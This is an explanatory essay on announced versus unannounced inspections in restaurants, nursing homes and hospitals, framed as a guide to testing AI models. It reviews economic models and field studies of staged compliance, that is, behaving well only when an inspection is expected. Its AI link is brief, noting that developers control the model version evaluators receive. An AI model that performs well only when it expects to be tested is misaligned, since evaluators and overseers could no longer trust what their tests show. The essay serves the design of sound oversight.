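# Announced and unannounced inspections: what the evidence shows, and what it means for testing AI models

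## What advance notice changes in an inspection

An inspection is a check by an outside body on whether an organisation follows a set of rules. Public agencies inspect restaurants, nursing homes, mines and drug plants. Large retailers send auditors to the factories that make their clothes, and accounting regulators review the work of audit firms. The inspector usually spends a few hours or days on site and must judge from that how the place runs for the rest of the year. The accuracy of that judgement depends partly on whether anyone there knew the visit was coming.

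The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where outside evaluators test developers' models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews that outsiders carry out inside AI companies, lists four options for timing: unannounced random spot checks, reviews at the developer's discretion, periodic reviews, and reviews that follow a particular event. Its precedents for surprise visits are nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene. Most of the evidence, and nearly all of the theory, comes from older fields like these.

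### How much notice, and of what

An *announced inspection* is one whose date the firm learns in advance, sometimes months ahead. A *short-notice inspection* comes with a few hours' or a few days' warning. An *unannounced inspection* comes with no notice of the date. Some programmes also call visits with very short notice unannounced, so how much warning a manager could have had depends on the programme's cut-off.

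How much a firm gains from a given length of warning depends on what it would have to fix. One day is enough to scrub a kitchen or fill the gaps in a logbook, but far too little to train staff or replace a ventilation system. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) point out in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that teachers already use this distinction when they tend to give random quizzes on material that students can cram overnight, to little lasting benefit, and usually schedule the tests that require sustained study.

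A firm can also expect a visit that is formally unannounced. A *predictable inspection* is one whose date the firm can guess from a pattern, a rule or a tip-off. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, plotted the timing of visits in nine US programmes, including those covering New York City restaurants, mines, public housing, and the makers of drugs, food and tobacco products. In every programme, the time since the last visit strongly predicted whether the next was close. This happens because an agency that has to visit every firm at regular intervals ends up visiting each one when its turn comes.

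Before an inspection, a firm may know the exact date, the likely period, the scope (which rules or which part of the site the inspector will look at) or the sample (which rooms, batches, records or workers). In the Indian state of Jharkhand, auditors checked local officials' spending between 2016 and 2019 in random order, but audited nobody twice until they had audited everyone once. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, officials could see who had already been audited, so the longer they waited, the better they could predict the likely period of their own audit, even without being told a date. Officials audited early could relax until the round was over.

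The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, inspects each audit firm every year or every three years, depending on the firm's size, so the firm knows roughly when to expect an inspection. But the board examines a random sample of audits that the firm has already finished. Somebody might still doctor the files, but advance notice doesn't let the firm redo the audits.

Sometimes the inspected party knows the date and also controls the sample. Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2005) compared the punishments in 41,803 incidents in which two students were suspended together. Schools always punished low performers more harshly than high performers, but the gap grew substantially during the state testing period, and only in the grades that took the tests. Schools were apparently using suspensions to keep weak students from taking the tests. In AI testing, the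 sample includes the version of the model that the evaluator receives.

### Detection, deterrence and a firm that counts its money

Inspectors have two aims, detection and deterrence, and an inspection that achieves one often, but not always, achieves the other. *Detection* is how much of the true non-compliance an inspection finds. *Deterrence* is how far the prospect of an inspection makes firms comply when they are not being inspected. The obvious worry about advance notice is *staged compliance*, which economists call window dressing, where a firm meets the rules, or appears to, only for the inspection. An example with round numbers shows how notice affects detection and deterrence.

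Suppose a firm cares only about money and must spend 100 a day to follow a rule. An inspector visits once a year, and the firm pays 10,000 if it is found in breach that day. Past breaches leave no trace, so the inspector can't detect them.

Suppose first that the firm knows the date. It follows the rule on that one day, spends 100, and gets a clean report. Following the rule all year would have cost 36,500.

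If the date is instead fully random, each day has a 1 in 365 chance of a visit, whatever has happened before. A day in breach then carries an expected fine of 10,000 / 365, or about 27. That is less than the 100 it costs to comply for a day, so the firm never complies. The inspector catches it at every visit, on average once a year, and after paying the 10,000 fine the firm is still 26,500 better off than a competitor that complies.

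Finally, suppose the firm can narrow the date to a 30-day period. Each day in breach during that period carries an expected fine of 10,000 / 30, or about 333, so complying is cheaper. The firm complies for the 30 days, or until the inspector has visited, and again looks clean. It has no reason to stop earlier, since each day without a visit makes a visit the next day more likely.

| What the firm knows | Fine | Expected fine for a day in breach | Days of compliance in the year | What the inspector finds |
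|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact date | 10,000 | 10,000 on the day, otherwise 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| A 30-day period | 10,000 | 333 or more in the period, otherwise 0 | Up to 30 | Nothing |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 27 | 0 | A violation at every visit |
| Nothing | 40,000 | 110 | 365 | Nothing |

With a fine of 10,000, surprise inspections raise detection from zero to 100%. They also lead to the worst conduct of the three arrangements, because the risk of being caught on any single day is too small to deter a breach. For surprise to deter breaches, the fine would have to exceed 36,500 (365 days at 100 each). Alternatively, the agency could keep the fine at 10,000 and send inspectors at random four times a year on average, which would bring the expected cost of a day in breach to about 110.

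Even a randomly chosen date can become more predictable as the year passes. If the agency promises exactly one visit per calendar year and picks the day at random, the firm can do what the officials in Jharkhand did. If nobody has come before 24 September, 99 days of the year remain, the chance of a visit that day is 1 in 99, the expected fine is 101, and the firm starts to comply. The firm gets that far without a visit in a little over a quarter of years, and the inspector then finds it complying.

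If surprise works only when the penalty is big enough, regulators could raise the penalty. Economists have long known that, in theory, a tiny chance of inspection with an enormous fine would be enough to deter violations. Varas and colleagues list some reasons why such fines are rare. Regulators have little scope to fine a public school, and audit firms seldom pay PCAOB fines large enough to matter to them. Firms can also spend money to avoid getting caught. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models this spending and finds that the best fine is the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but may be lower when the regulator announces them.

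### When a predictable date works better

The Stanford economist Edward Lazear took the problem of thin resources to its logical end. His argument, which reached print as Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, is about police on a road, and the algebra is short. There are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays K if caught. If the police hide, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is G/Z, and the driver speeds everywhere whenever KG/Z is less than V. If the police announce where they are, the driver slows down on those G miles, as long as K is greater than V, and speeds on all the others. So announcing is better when

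KG/Z < V < K.

For the firm in the worked example, with days in place of miles, Z is 365, G is 1, K is 10,000 and V is 100. V is therefore more than KG/Z, which is about 27, but less than K. The agency does better to announce the inspection, because the firm then complies for one day instead of none.

Lazear also considered a policy between full secrecy and full disclosure, in which the police name a stretch of road and patrol it at random. The earlier version of the article, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004), gives a real example. On the Fourth of July weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada line. An agency inspecting the firm above could likewise announce a visit on a random day within a given 99-day window. The firm would then comply until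 the inspector came, for an average of 50 days, which is far longer than in any row of the table with the same fine.

Whether to announce what an inspection will cover depends partly on how much compliance costs the firm. Lazear gives the example of an exam with 100 things to learn, 10 questions, a penalty of 0.5 for each question a student cannot answer, and an effort of learning each item that varies between 0 and 1. If most items are hard to learn, students learn 2.5 items on average when the teacher announces the questions and 0.25 when the teacher keeps them secret. If most items are easy to learn, they learn 7.5 items when the questions are announced and 9.75 when they are secret. For inspections, this suggests surprise visits to firms that are already close to complying, and a narrower, announced target for firms that find compliance very costly. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*,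 Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) reach the related conclusion that bursts of heavy policing at random intervals can be part of the best enforcement strategy. Belgian data on speeding supported implications of their theory.

In Lazear's model, the regulator wants only compliance. He notes that tests also provide information, and that modeling this would require following events over time. Even in his setting, deterring cheating can conflict with raising revenue. A tax office with few auditors deters more cheating if it announces which deductions it will check, but it collects more money if it doesn't, because then everyone cheats and those it catches pay a fine on top of the tax.

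Varas and colleagues built the model over time. Their firm has a quality that is either high or low and drifts between the two, depending on the firm's effort. Customers cannot see quality, so the firm lives off its reputation, and an inspection reveals the truth to everyone. There are no fines. The regulator commits itself in advance to a timing policy, pays a cost for each visit, and wants the firm to make full effort at all times. For that to happen, the next inspection must never look too far away. Formally, at every moment t before the next inspection, which comes at time T,

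E[e^(−(r+λ)(T−t))] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ,

where r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, λ the speed at which quality changes and k the cost of effort. The left-hand side shrinks as the expected visit recedes.

With a fixed schedule, that condition is hardest to meet just after a visit, when the next one is a whole cycle away. The regulator has to make the cycle short enough to meet it then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the cycle. Random visits at a constant rate avoid this waste because the expected wait for the next visit is always the same. With values that Varas and colleagues use for an illustration (r = 0.1, λ = 1, k = 0.2), their formulas allow at most 1.4 units of time between scheduled visits, while random visits can be 3.2 units apart on average. In this example, the regulator gets the same effort with fewer than half the visits.

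Fixed dates serve the regulator's other aim, which is to know the firm's quality. The regulator knows the quality just after a visit, so a second visit the next day would be a waste of money. That knowledge gradually goes out of date, and the regulator can work out in advance the best date to refresh it. Periodic reviews are therefore best when effort is not much of a problem and the regulator mainly needs information, while visits at a constant random rate are best when only incentives matter. In between, the optimal policy is a mixture that an agency can run with two lists. A firm that has just had a visit goes on a holiday list for a set time. When that time ends, the agency inspects a fraction of those firms immediately and moves the rest to a second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

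Varas and colleagues seem to contradict Lazear on one point. In their model, expensive inspections push the regulator towards random timing, whereas in his, scarce police push it towards announcing. The results differ because Varas and colleagues insist on full effort from every firm at all times and look for the cheapest way to get it, while Lazear takes the number of police as given and accepts that some drivers will speed. The first model suits an agency whose budget and fines could in principle secure full compliance. The second suits an agency that is nowhere near that point, like the one in the worked example.

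Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, model an agent working on a project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and a principal who fires the agent if an inspection uncovers shirking. Predictable inspections are optimal if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as in a start-up, and random ones are optimal if work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in running a plant safely. Someone who neglects a dangerous plant may see it fail before a distant inspection date, so that date does little to deter shirking, and the threat of inspection has to be near at all times. Someone who neglects a research project only prolongs it, and will still be there when the inspection comes.

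Most of what health, food and safety inspectors look at is work of the second kind, which favours surprise. But this distinction matters less than how long evidence lasts. In the main version of Ball and Knoepfle's model, shirking leaves permanent evidence, so tidying up before a known date is useless. When they let the evidence fade quickly once the agent goes back to work, last-minute effort works, and random inspection becomes optimal again. Probably the most practical question to ask of any inspection regime is how much of last month's conduct is still visible on the day. A dirty kitchen can be cleaned overnight, and an understaffed ward can be fully staffed for a week, though the payroll will show what the staffing was before.

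Another argument for fixed dates applies where firms can report their own failures. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a regulator who wants firms both to comply and to disclose any failures. They find that the regulator achieves the most compliance possible in their setting by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while a firm is reporting itself as non-compliant.

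Theory alone does not establish the size of these effects. Gandhi and colleagues, who describe their paper as the first to examine predictability empirically, estimate that making visits to US nursing homes truly unpredictable would increase the homes' effort as much as 10 per cent more visits would, but would yield slightly less information.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

The difference in recorded violations between an agency's announced and unannounced visits is hard to interpret as the effect of notice, for two reasons.

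Comparing violation rates at announced and surprise visits can mislead, because inspectors do not choose firms for surprise visits at random. Restaurant inspections often follow a customer's complaint, and US workplace inspectors respond to news of a hazard. Inspectors who already suspect a firm have good reason not to warn it. For example, if one in ten ordinary firms breaks a rule and announced visits catch half of those, 5 per cent of announced visits will find a violation. If the agency saves its surprise visits for firms with complaints against them, four in ten of which break the rule, and those visits catch every offender, 40 per cent of surprise visits will find a violation. That is eight times the announced rate, but surprise only doubles the rate of detection, and the remaining factor of four comes from visiting worse firms. The bias can also run the other way. In New York, a restaurant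 that fails a hygiene inspection can get a quick re-inspection, so the visits that restaurants expect include many to kitchens with a poor record.

Comparing similar firms would remove that problem but not the other. The number of violations an inspector finds is the number that firms commit multiplied by the share that inspectors detect, and notice can change both. In the table above, the three firms with clean reports complied for one day, for up to 30 days and all year. The only firm with a bad report behaved almost exactly like the one that complied for one day. If an agency drops its advance notice and inspectors find more violations, detection has probably improved, since firms have had little time to change. If the count then falls over the following years, the threat of surprise may be working or firms may have learned to guess the dates, and the agency can't tell which from the counts.

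Inspection results can still be useful for ranking. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) conclude that the inspection ratings of US nursing homes are unlikely to reflect absolute quality, because homes respond strategically to inspections, but that the ratings do predict which homes are better than others. This would be expected if most homes made themselves look better for inspectors and the good ones still had fewer problems to hide. A ranking can help a family choose between two homes, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a home is safe.

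To learn how organisations actually behave, researchers need a measure that does not come from the inspector, and these are rare. Gandhi and colleagues note that compliance is typically visible only during inspections. They used daily payroll data, patient assessments and death records to see what nursing homes did between inspections. The one notable earlier exception they name is Zou (2021), which used satellite readings of air quality to find breaches of the US Clean Air Act on days without monitoring. Researchers can also find or create settings where suspicion does not affect who gets advance notice. They have done this in a few places, with differing results. Surprise visits turned up more violations than announced ones in Las Vegas restaurants, but no more problems in a randomised trial of Danish hospitals.

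## Restaurants: surprise visits compared with visits that could be predicted

The Southern Nevada Health District inspects every licensed food establishment at least once a year without notice, and it saves on travel by inspecting several in one trip. This can unintentionally warn some managers. A large Las Vegas casino may have several kitchens, each with its own permit. The manager of the first kitchen inspected gets no warning, but if the inspector goes on to the others, their managers have had time to hear about the visit.

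Because of this habit, inspectors visit both surprised and warned kitchens in the same building, often on the same day. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, used this to measure how a short warning affects inspection results.

### Comparing each kitchen with itself

The health district gives five demerits for a critical violation, one directly related to foodborne illness or injury, such as food held at an unsafe temperature. It gives three for a major violation, such as badly washed utensils. A restaurant with 10 demerits or fewer normally gets an A, which it must post where customers will see it on the way in. A restaurant with more than 40 has to close.

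In Makofske's sample, restaurants averaged 8.4 demerits when the inspector visited them first and 5.7 when the inspector visited them later, a gap of 46 per cent. Much of that gap is not due to warning, because some restaurants are both dirtier than others and more likely to be visited first. Makofske therefore compared each restaurant only with itself. If a restaurant gets 9 demerits in a year when the inspector starts there and 7 in a year when the inspector reaches it third, it contributes a difference of 2, regardless of how clean other restaurants are.

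The analysis included only restaurants that had at least one inspection of each kind, which left 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in 704 buildings between January 2014 and March 2020. Makofske also adjusted for the inspector, hour, day of the week, month and year. The gap shrank by more than half, to 1.2 demerits, but surprise inspections still gave 21 per cent more demerits than the same restaurants got when they had some warning.

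On average, the inspector reached the later kitchens 84 minutes after starting in the first one. That is too little time to replace a refrigerator, but enough for a manager to move chicken off the counter and tell the cooks to wash their hands. If warning explains the gap, the gap should appear only in violations that staff can fix quickly, so Makofske separated those from the rest.

| Found per inspection | When warned | Extra when inspected first | Increase |
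|---|---|---|---|
| Demerits | 5.73 | 1.19 | 21% |
| Critical violations | 0.46 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Major violations | 1.15 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Lapses a reminder to staff can cure | 0.32 | 0.08 | 26% |
| Those lapses plus other quick fixes | 0.84 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Faults nobody can fix the same day (plumbing, equipment, pests) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5% |

The estimate in the last row is close to zero, as expected. But inspectors found few faults of that kind, and the 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 16 per cent fewer to 26 per cent more. The evidence for a difference between quick and slow fixes is therefore weaker than it looks from the averages.

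In absolute terms the effect is modest. Inspectors found about one extra critical violation for every seven surprise visits, and average scores of 6.9 and 5.7 demerits both earn an A. But less than an hour and a half of accidental warning removed nearly a quarter of the critical violations that inspectors would otherwise have found. A restaurant with a week's notice could presumably do more, though the Las Vegas data cannot show how much.

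Makofske had tried the idea earlier, with cruder data from Los Angeles County, in *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance* (2019). The county recorded the date of each inspection but not the hour, so he could not tell which kitchen in a building was inspected first. He instead compared days when an establishment was the only one inspected in its building with days when it was one of several. Establishments had both kinds of day mostly because the county inspects riskier kitchens up to three times a year and low-risk ones less often, so neighbours' inspections coincide only some of the time.

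The sample was 9,545 inspections of 1,913 establishments between October 2015 and March 2018. When an establishment's inspection was the only one that day, inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations and 16.3 per cent more major critical violations, the most serious kind, and deducted 9.1 per cent more points than on days with several inspections. These figures are probably too low, because one inspection on each day with several was still a surprise, but Makofske had to count it as warned. If there were exactly two inspections on each such day, half of those counted as warned were really surprises, and the true gap would be about twice as large. The Los Angeles result would then be fairly close to the one from Las Vegas.

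### Did the kitchen change, or the inspector?

An inspector who distrusts one kitchen may go there first, and first inspections would then look worse even if warning made no difference. To check for this in Las Vegas, Makofske adjusted for each restaurant's score at its previous inspection, dropped visits in which the inspector saw only one kitchen, and looked separately at inspectors who had not done the restaurant's previous inspection. The gap stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 demerits in all three tests.

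Those checks deal with what an inspector could learn from the files, but they can't rule out the influence of what an inspector notices on walking in. Makofske allowed for this in one case. Bars inside restaurants have their own permits, and inspectors normally inspect the restaurant before its bar. He left out 725 visits in which they began with the bar or another smaller unit, because the inspector might already have judged that the restaurant looked clean. The same kind of first impression could affect the order in which an inspector inspects the kitchens in a food court, though the data show no sign of it there.

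Inspectors' tiredness could also be mistaken for the effect of warning, because a warned kitchen always comes later in the visit. Makofske points to work by Ibanez and Toffel, who found in data from Illinois, New Jersey and Alaska that inspectors cite fewer violations later in their shifts. When Makofske kept only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, the gap between warned and unwarned kitchens hardly changed.

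Data from Florida give a rough idea of how much tiredness could matter. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analysed 426,831 restaurant inspections and allowed for how many the inspector had already done that day. Their estimates imply that an inspector reports about 5 per cent fewer violations in the second inspection of the day than in the first, and about 3 per cent fewer in each one after that. These drops are too small to produce a gap of 21 per cent.

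Less strict inspection is harder to rule out. An inspector who has just marked down one kitchen may go easier on its neighbour, or may hurry to finish the building. Restricting the hours since the start of the shift doesn't address this, because the second kitchen is still inspected after the first. Makofske's better answer is that leniency or fatigue has no obvious reason to reduce mainly the recorded faults that staff can fix quickly. But haste could produce part of this pattern, because an inspector has to stand and watch to catch a cook who skips handwashing, while a broken water heater is hard to overlook. Warning is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap, since managers had the time and the motive to act on it.

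Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a large building together and having them start in different kitchens at the same time, which the district already did occasionally. This requires no extra inspections, and inspectors reach every kitchen in the first round without warning.

### When the manager knows the inspector

A restaurant can also learn what an inspection will cover without knowing the date, if the same inspector always comes. Florida inspects restaurants unannounced, and Jin and Lee followed 60,976 of them and 358 inspectors up to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27 per cent more than the 7.38 reported by inspectors who had been there before. The count dropped sharply on the new inspector's second visit, then declined slightly until the next new inspector arrived, when it jumped again.

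The increase was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more times. After one to three visits by the same inspector, a new inspector reported 32 per cent more critical violations than a returning one. After four to six visits, the difference was 49 per cent.

Jin and Lee considered two explanations for the pattern and largely rejected both. The first was that the state might send new inspectors to dirty restaurants. But inspectors mostly cover areas near their homes, and the pattern held when Jin and Lee used only the changes of inspector that came from retirements and new hires in the district. The second was that inspectors might become friendly or corrupt. But only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to fines, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from an inspector's goodwill.

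That left two explanations. One is that managers learn what their usual inspector cares about and prepare for it. Inspectors differ widely in this. Leaving out a few outliers, the strictest reported about 20 more violations per inspection than the most lenient, in a state where the average was 7.9. A manager who knows that the usual inspector is strict about bathrooms and lax about food temperatures will clean the bathrooms. The other explanation is that inspectors become less thorough, checking everything on a first visit but later going back to the places where they found problems before.

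To separate the effect of surprise from that of fresh attention, Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's strictness from their whole record across restaurants, then tested whether a restaurant did worse when a new inspector was stricter than the last. The effect of surprise was small. A new inspector who was 65 per cent stricter on critical violations than her predecessor found about 2 per cent more of them than if the restaurant had expected her. There was no effect for the middle category of violations, and the effect was reversed for the least serious. Fresh attention accounted for much more of the difference between inspectors. After allowing for differences in strictness, a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector would have on a second visit, or about half to two-thirds of the raw 27 per cent difference.

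The evidence that restaurants tailor their efforts to a known inspector is thin, and most of the effect seems to come from the inspector's behavior. But a manager can predict an inspector's fading attention just as they can predict the inspector's personal taste. If the inspector always starts with the sink that failed last year, the manager knows to fix the sink and can leave the storeroom alone. A restaurant that knows its inspector therefore has notice of what the inspection will cover, even though the date is secret.

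In Jin and Lee's simulations, assigning inspectors at random within each district would raise the share of inspections done by inspectors new to the restaurant from 27 per cent to more than 80 per cent, and inspectors would detect 17.6 per cent more critical violations. Training everyone to be as strict as the strictest inspector would increase detection at least twelve times as much. Rotation adds travel time, but it looks more realistic, because no health department could expect training to make all its inspectors that strict.

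### Inspections by video appointment

The Las Vegas and Los Angeles data cover only the days when an inspector came. A warned kitchen that cleans up in 84 minutes is cleaner for its next customers. Any harm would come on other days, because a restaurant that expects some warning has less reason to keep up its standards between inspections. Makofske needed a different setting to study this effect on deterrence.

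*Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) examines a change in food inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona. On 20 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the county's inspectors began using video calls to check kitchens that served vulnerable people, mostly in hospitals, nursing homes and assisted living facilities. The inspector made an appointment with the person in charge, who was told to have a thermometer and a torch ready. Most other food businesses continued to get unannounced visits in person. The paper compares the two groups before, during and after the change, using 619 establishments that moved to video and 13,660 with the same kinds of permit that did not.

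Inspectors see less by video than on site, so a fall in recorded violations could come from the format as well as from the appointment. To isolate the effect of the appointment, Makofske first tracked violations of five rules that inspectors check by measurement in both formats, such as whether cold food is cold enough and whether the cleaning solution contains enough sanitiser. Before the pandemic, the number of these violations had followed the same trend in the establishments later inspected by video and in the comparison group. After allowing for changes in the comparison group, video inspections found 53 per cent fewer of these violations than earlier on-site inspections of the same establishments had.

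Staged compliance fits the timing of the fall much better than learning does. The county had hoped that managers would learn good habits by taking the readings themselves, but a fall caused by learning should have built up over time and lasted. Nearly all of the fall appeared at the first video inspection, before anyone could have learned from doing one, and it disappeared when inspectors came back in person without notice.

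Managers' choices about publicity are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Before every inspection in Maricopa, the person in charge decides whether the county will publish a letter grade, and cannot change the decision afterwards. The share choosing to have a grade published rose from about 80 to 85 per cent when inspections moved to video appointments, as it would if managers felt sure of a good result. But most of that rise persisted after surprise visits returned, so confidence about the appointment cannot fully explain it.

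The 53 per cent figure has its own weakness, because it may include the effect of the video format as well as advance notice. During a video inspection, the manager opened the containers and held the thermometer, so the kitchen had some control over what was measured. The manager could take an accurate reading from the coldest shelf of a refrigerator, whereas an inspector in the room might have chosen a different shelf.

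The first unannounced visit after the video period is informative about deterrence because the county had not told the public that it would resume these visits, so restaurants probably still expected appointments. Video inspections had found 41 per cent fewer violations of all kinds than inspections before the pandemic. The first surprise visits found 28 per cent more than before the pandemic, according to Makofske's April 2025 revision. In the previous draft, the rise was 25 per cent, or about 15 per cent with less weight on minor violations. By the second consecutive surprise visit, the weighted count was back near its pre-pandemic level.

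This is the most direct evidence from restaurants and kitchens that announcing inspections makes everyday conduct worse, but differences between inspectors could explain part of the result. In Florida, Jin and Lee found that an inspector who has never seen a kitchen in person looks harder than one who knows it, and that the count of violations falls at the next visit. The count in Maricopa also jumped and then fell when on-site inspections returned. Makofske's 2024 draft does not adjust for who the inspector was. If most of the returning inspectors were new to the building, an effect of the size that Jin and Lee found would account for around half of the 28 per cent. Staff shortages in nursing homes and hospitals during the pandemic could account for some of the rest. Makofske checked for a pandemic effect using 116 surprise inspections from March and April 2020 and found none, but a single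 month at the start is weak evidence about the strain a year later.

Another result makes the deterrence reading more plausible. Makofske divided the higher-risk establishments by their worst inspection in 2018. Those with serious violations that year did more than 40 per cent worse on the weighted count under the video regime, while those with a spotless 2018 barely changed. If fresh inspectors explained the decline, they would be expected to find more in both groups. Some kitchens seem to keep their standards for reasons unrelated to inspection, while others seem to do so only when an inspector might turn up. Makofske proposes taking some routine inspections away from spotless low-risk establishments and giving high-risk establishments an extra one after a severe result.

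In Lazear's exam example, by contrast, students who found learning very difficult learned more when the teacher announced the questions. Both results can be right, because most of the Maricopa kitchens with poor records in 2018 could evidently comply when they had an appointment. The question was whether they would comply without one.

### An announced programme that reported benefits

None of these studies counted sick customers. A violation is only a risk of illness, and research on the link between the two is inconsistent. Studies in Seattle and Los Angeles found that restaurants with poor inspection results were more likely to have outbreaks or other cases of food poisoning, while a study in Miami found that routine inspections did not predict outbreaks. One restaurant in the American South caused an outbreak after passing four inspections, the last two days earlier. *Beneficial Effects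 of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) reviews these findings and is also the main study to report that announced inspections improved restaurants.

Minneapolis started its programme in June 2002 for about 1,000 restaurants with high-risk food operations. Each year, every restaurant was due to get an announced inspection and then an unannounced one. The announced inspection began with a long interview, in which the inspector asked the person in charge how the kitchen worked, tested their understanding of foodborne illness and discussed the restaurant's particular hazards. The inspector then did a normal walk-through of the premises.

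Reske and colleagues reviewed 1,314 routine inspections from June 2001 to August 2003. Inspectors recorded about half as many critical violations in announced inspections as in the unannounced ones before them. The researchers attribute this to an emphasis on discussion over enforcement, but kitchens that had tidied up for the date would produce the same result. The more interesting comparison is between 343 unannounced inspections that came before an announced one and 157 that came after. Inspectors cited the person in charge for not knowing how to prevent illness in 43 per cent of the earlier inspections and 30 per cent of the later ones. The share with citations for cross-contamination, such as failure to keep raw and cooked food apart, fell from 20 to 9 per cent.

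Four less serious kinds of violation also fell, but they fell in restaurants that had never had an announced inspection too, so the programme probably had little to do with those declines. The two critical kinds did not fall significantly in those other restaurants. Cross-contamination did drop there by about a fifth, though, with a wide margin of error, so the evidence that critical violations fell more in the programme's restaurants is weaker than the evidence that they fell there at all.

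The city did not choose restaurants for the programme at random, because inspectors could decide whom to visit first according to need. The restaurants that got an announced inspection had started out worse, with a median of four critical violations against three elsewhere. Their median afterwards was also three, but it might have fallen anyway, since restaurants that inspectors pick in a bad year usually do better next time. There were fewer than half as many inspections afterwards as before, so we don't know how the remaining restaurants would have done. The restaurants also got the interview and the advance notice together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Teaching a manager about cross-contamination may well reduce it, but an inspector could do that on an unannounced visit too.

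The inspectors who judged the results also had a stake in them. Fifty-nine per cent of the restaurant operators surveyed thought that announced inspections led to better relations with inspectors. If the same inspector explained food safety to a manager in the spring and tested the manager's knowledge in the autumn, a more generous mark would not be surprising. Florida's inspectors reported fewer violations on a second visit even without any such programme.

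In restaurants with an announced inspection, public complaints of foodborne illness rose from 14.6 per 1,000 restaurant-months before it to 24.9 after, while the rate in the other restaurants stayed around 7. Reske and colleagues think the most likely reason is size, because the restaurants in the programme were larger and served more people. Size explains why their rate was higher than elsewhere, but restaurants do not grow between inspections, so it could explain the rise only if the larger restaurants had their announced inspections earlier and so made up more of the "after" period. Alternatively, inspectors may have encouraged managers to report suspected illness, in which case more complaints would be a good sign. Reske and colleagues could not check this, and there were too few confirmed outbreaks to analyse.

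The study therefore gives weak evidence that an hour's conversation at an agreed time can improve what managers know. It gives even less evidence on whether these conversations could replace surprise visits, because Minneapolis kept them and Reske and colleagues measured every improvement at an unannounced inspection.

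## Hospitals: a randomised trial in Denmark and unannounced surveys in the United States

For decades most hospital inspectors came by appointment and tried to teach as well as check, rather like the Minneapolis restaurant inspectors on their announced visits. Their inspections are part of *accreditation*, in which an outside body judges whether a hospital meets a set of published standards. Accreditors call the inspections *surveys* and the inspectors *surveyors*. According to *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), more than 70 countries have accreditation programmes, and nearly all set the survey date in advance, usually by 6 to 12 months, so that hospitals can prepare.

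The standards cover matters such as how staff identify patients, give medicines and react to test results. Denmark's programme had 82 standards, split into 473 indicators that surveyors could score. The indicators covered four steps, checking whether the hospital had written a guideline, whether staff followed it, whether the hospital monitored the results, and whether it acted on them. Surveyors read documents and interview managers, but many also use the *tracer method*, in which they follow an actual patient's path through the hospital and check at each stage whether staff did what the standards require.

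### The Danish trial

Denmark had accredited its public hospitals since 2010, with a full survey every three years and a smaller one in between, all announced in advance. Critics objected that surveyors saw an "arranged reality", and doctors complained that preparing for surveys took time away from patients. The accreditor, the Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare, planned to revise its programme in 2016 and paid for a trial to help it decide whether to stop announcing surveys. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) set out the design, and Ehlers and colleagues reported the results.

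The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark. Ten were due a midterm survey and accepted the trial survey in its place. Of the other 20, 13 volunteered for an extra survey and seven refused. The 23 participants were 15 general, five psychiatric and three university hospitals. Within each type, the researchers randomly assigned hospitals to an unannounced survey (12 in total) or an announced one (11 in total).

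The researchers misled the hospitals so that none would know which group it was in. They gave each hospital a date for a meeting between the surveyors and its managers. Such meetings normally come straight after the survey, so every hospital assumed that surveyors would arrive two days before the meeting. The surveyors did so in the announced group, but arrived about three months earlier in the unannounced group.

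Nine surveyors did all the visits, in pairs of one doctor and one nurse. All had at least three years' experience, none inspected a hospital in their own region, and each did both announced and unannounced surveys. They spent two days tracing patients through the wards and reported to the managers on the third day. They scored each ward on 113 indicators drawn from 48 of the standards, most of them on a four-point scale from "consistent implementation" to "failure of implementation". Any score below the top mark counted as non-compliance in the analysis.

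The researchers expected surprise to double the non-compliance that surveyors recorded, from 5 per cent of ratings to 10 per cent.

| | Announced (11 hospitals) | Unannounced (12 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 7,683 | 8,519 |
| Below the top mark | 271 (3.5%) | 340 (4.0%) |
| Outright failure | 72 (0.9%) | 115 (1.3%) |

After adjusting for differences between indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated that unannounced surveys found 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points more to 1.3 points less, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also looked at eight standards critical to patient safety, on which a poor rating could cost a hospital its full accreditation in a normal survey. Every hospital fully met two of them. On the other six combined, the unannounced group did 0.8 points worse, with an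 interval from 4.0 points worse to 2.4 points better. The researchers concluded that unannounced surveys "were not more effective" at detecting quality problems in Danish hospitals.

### What size of effect the trial could have missed

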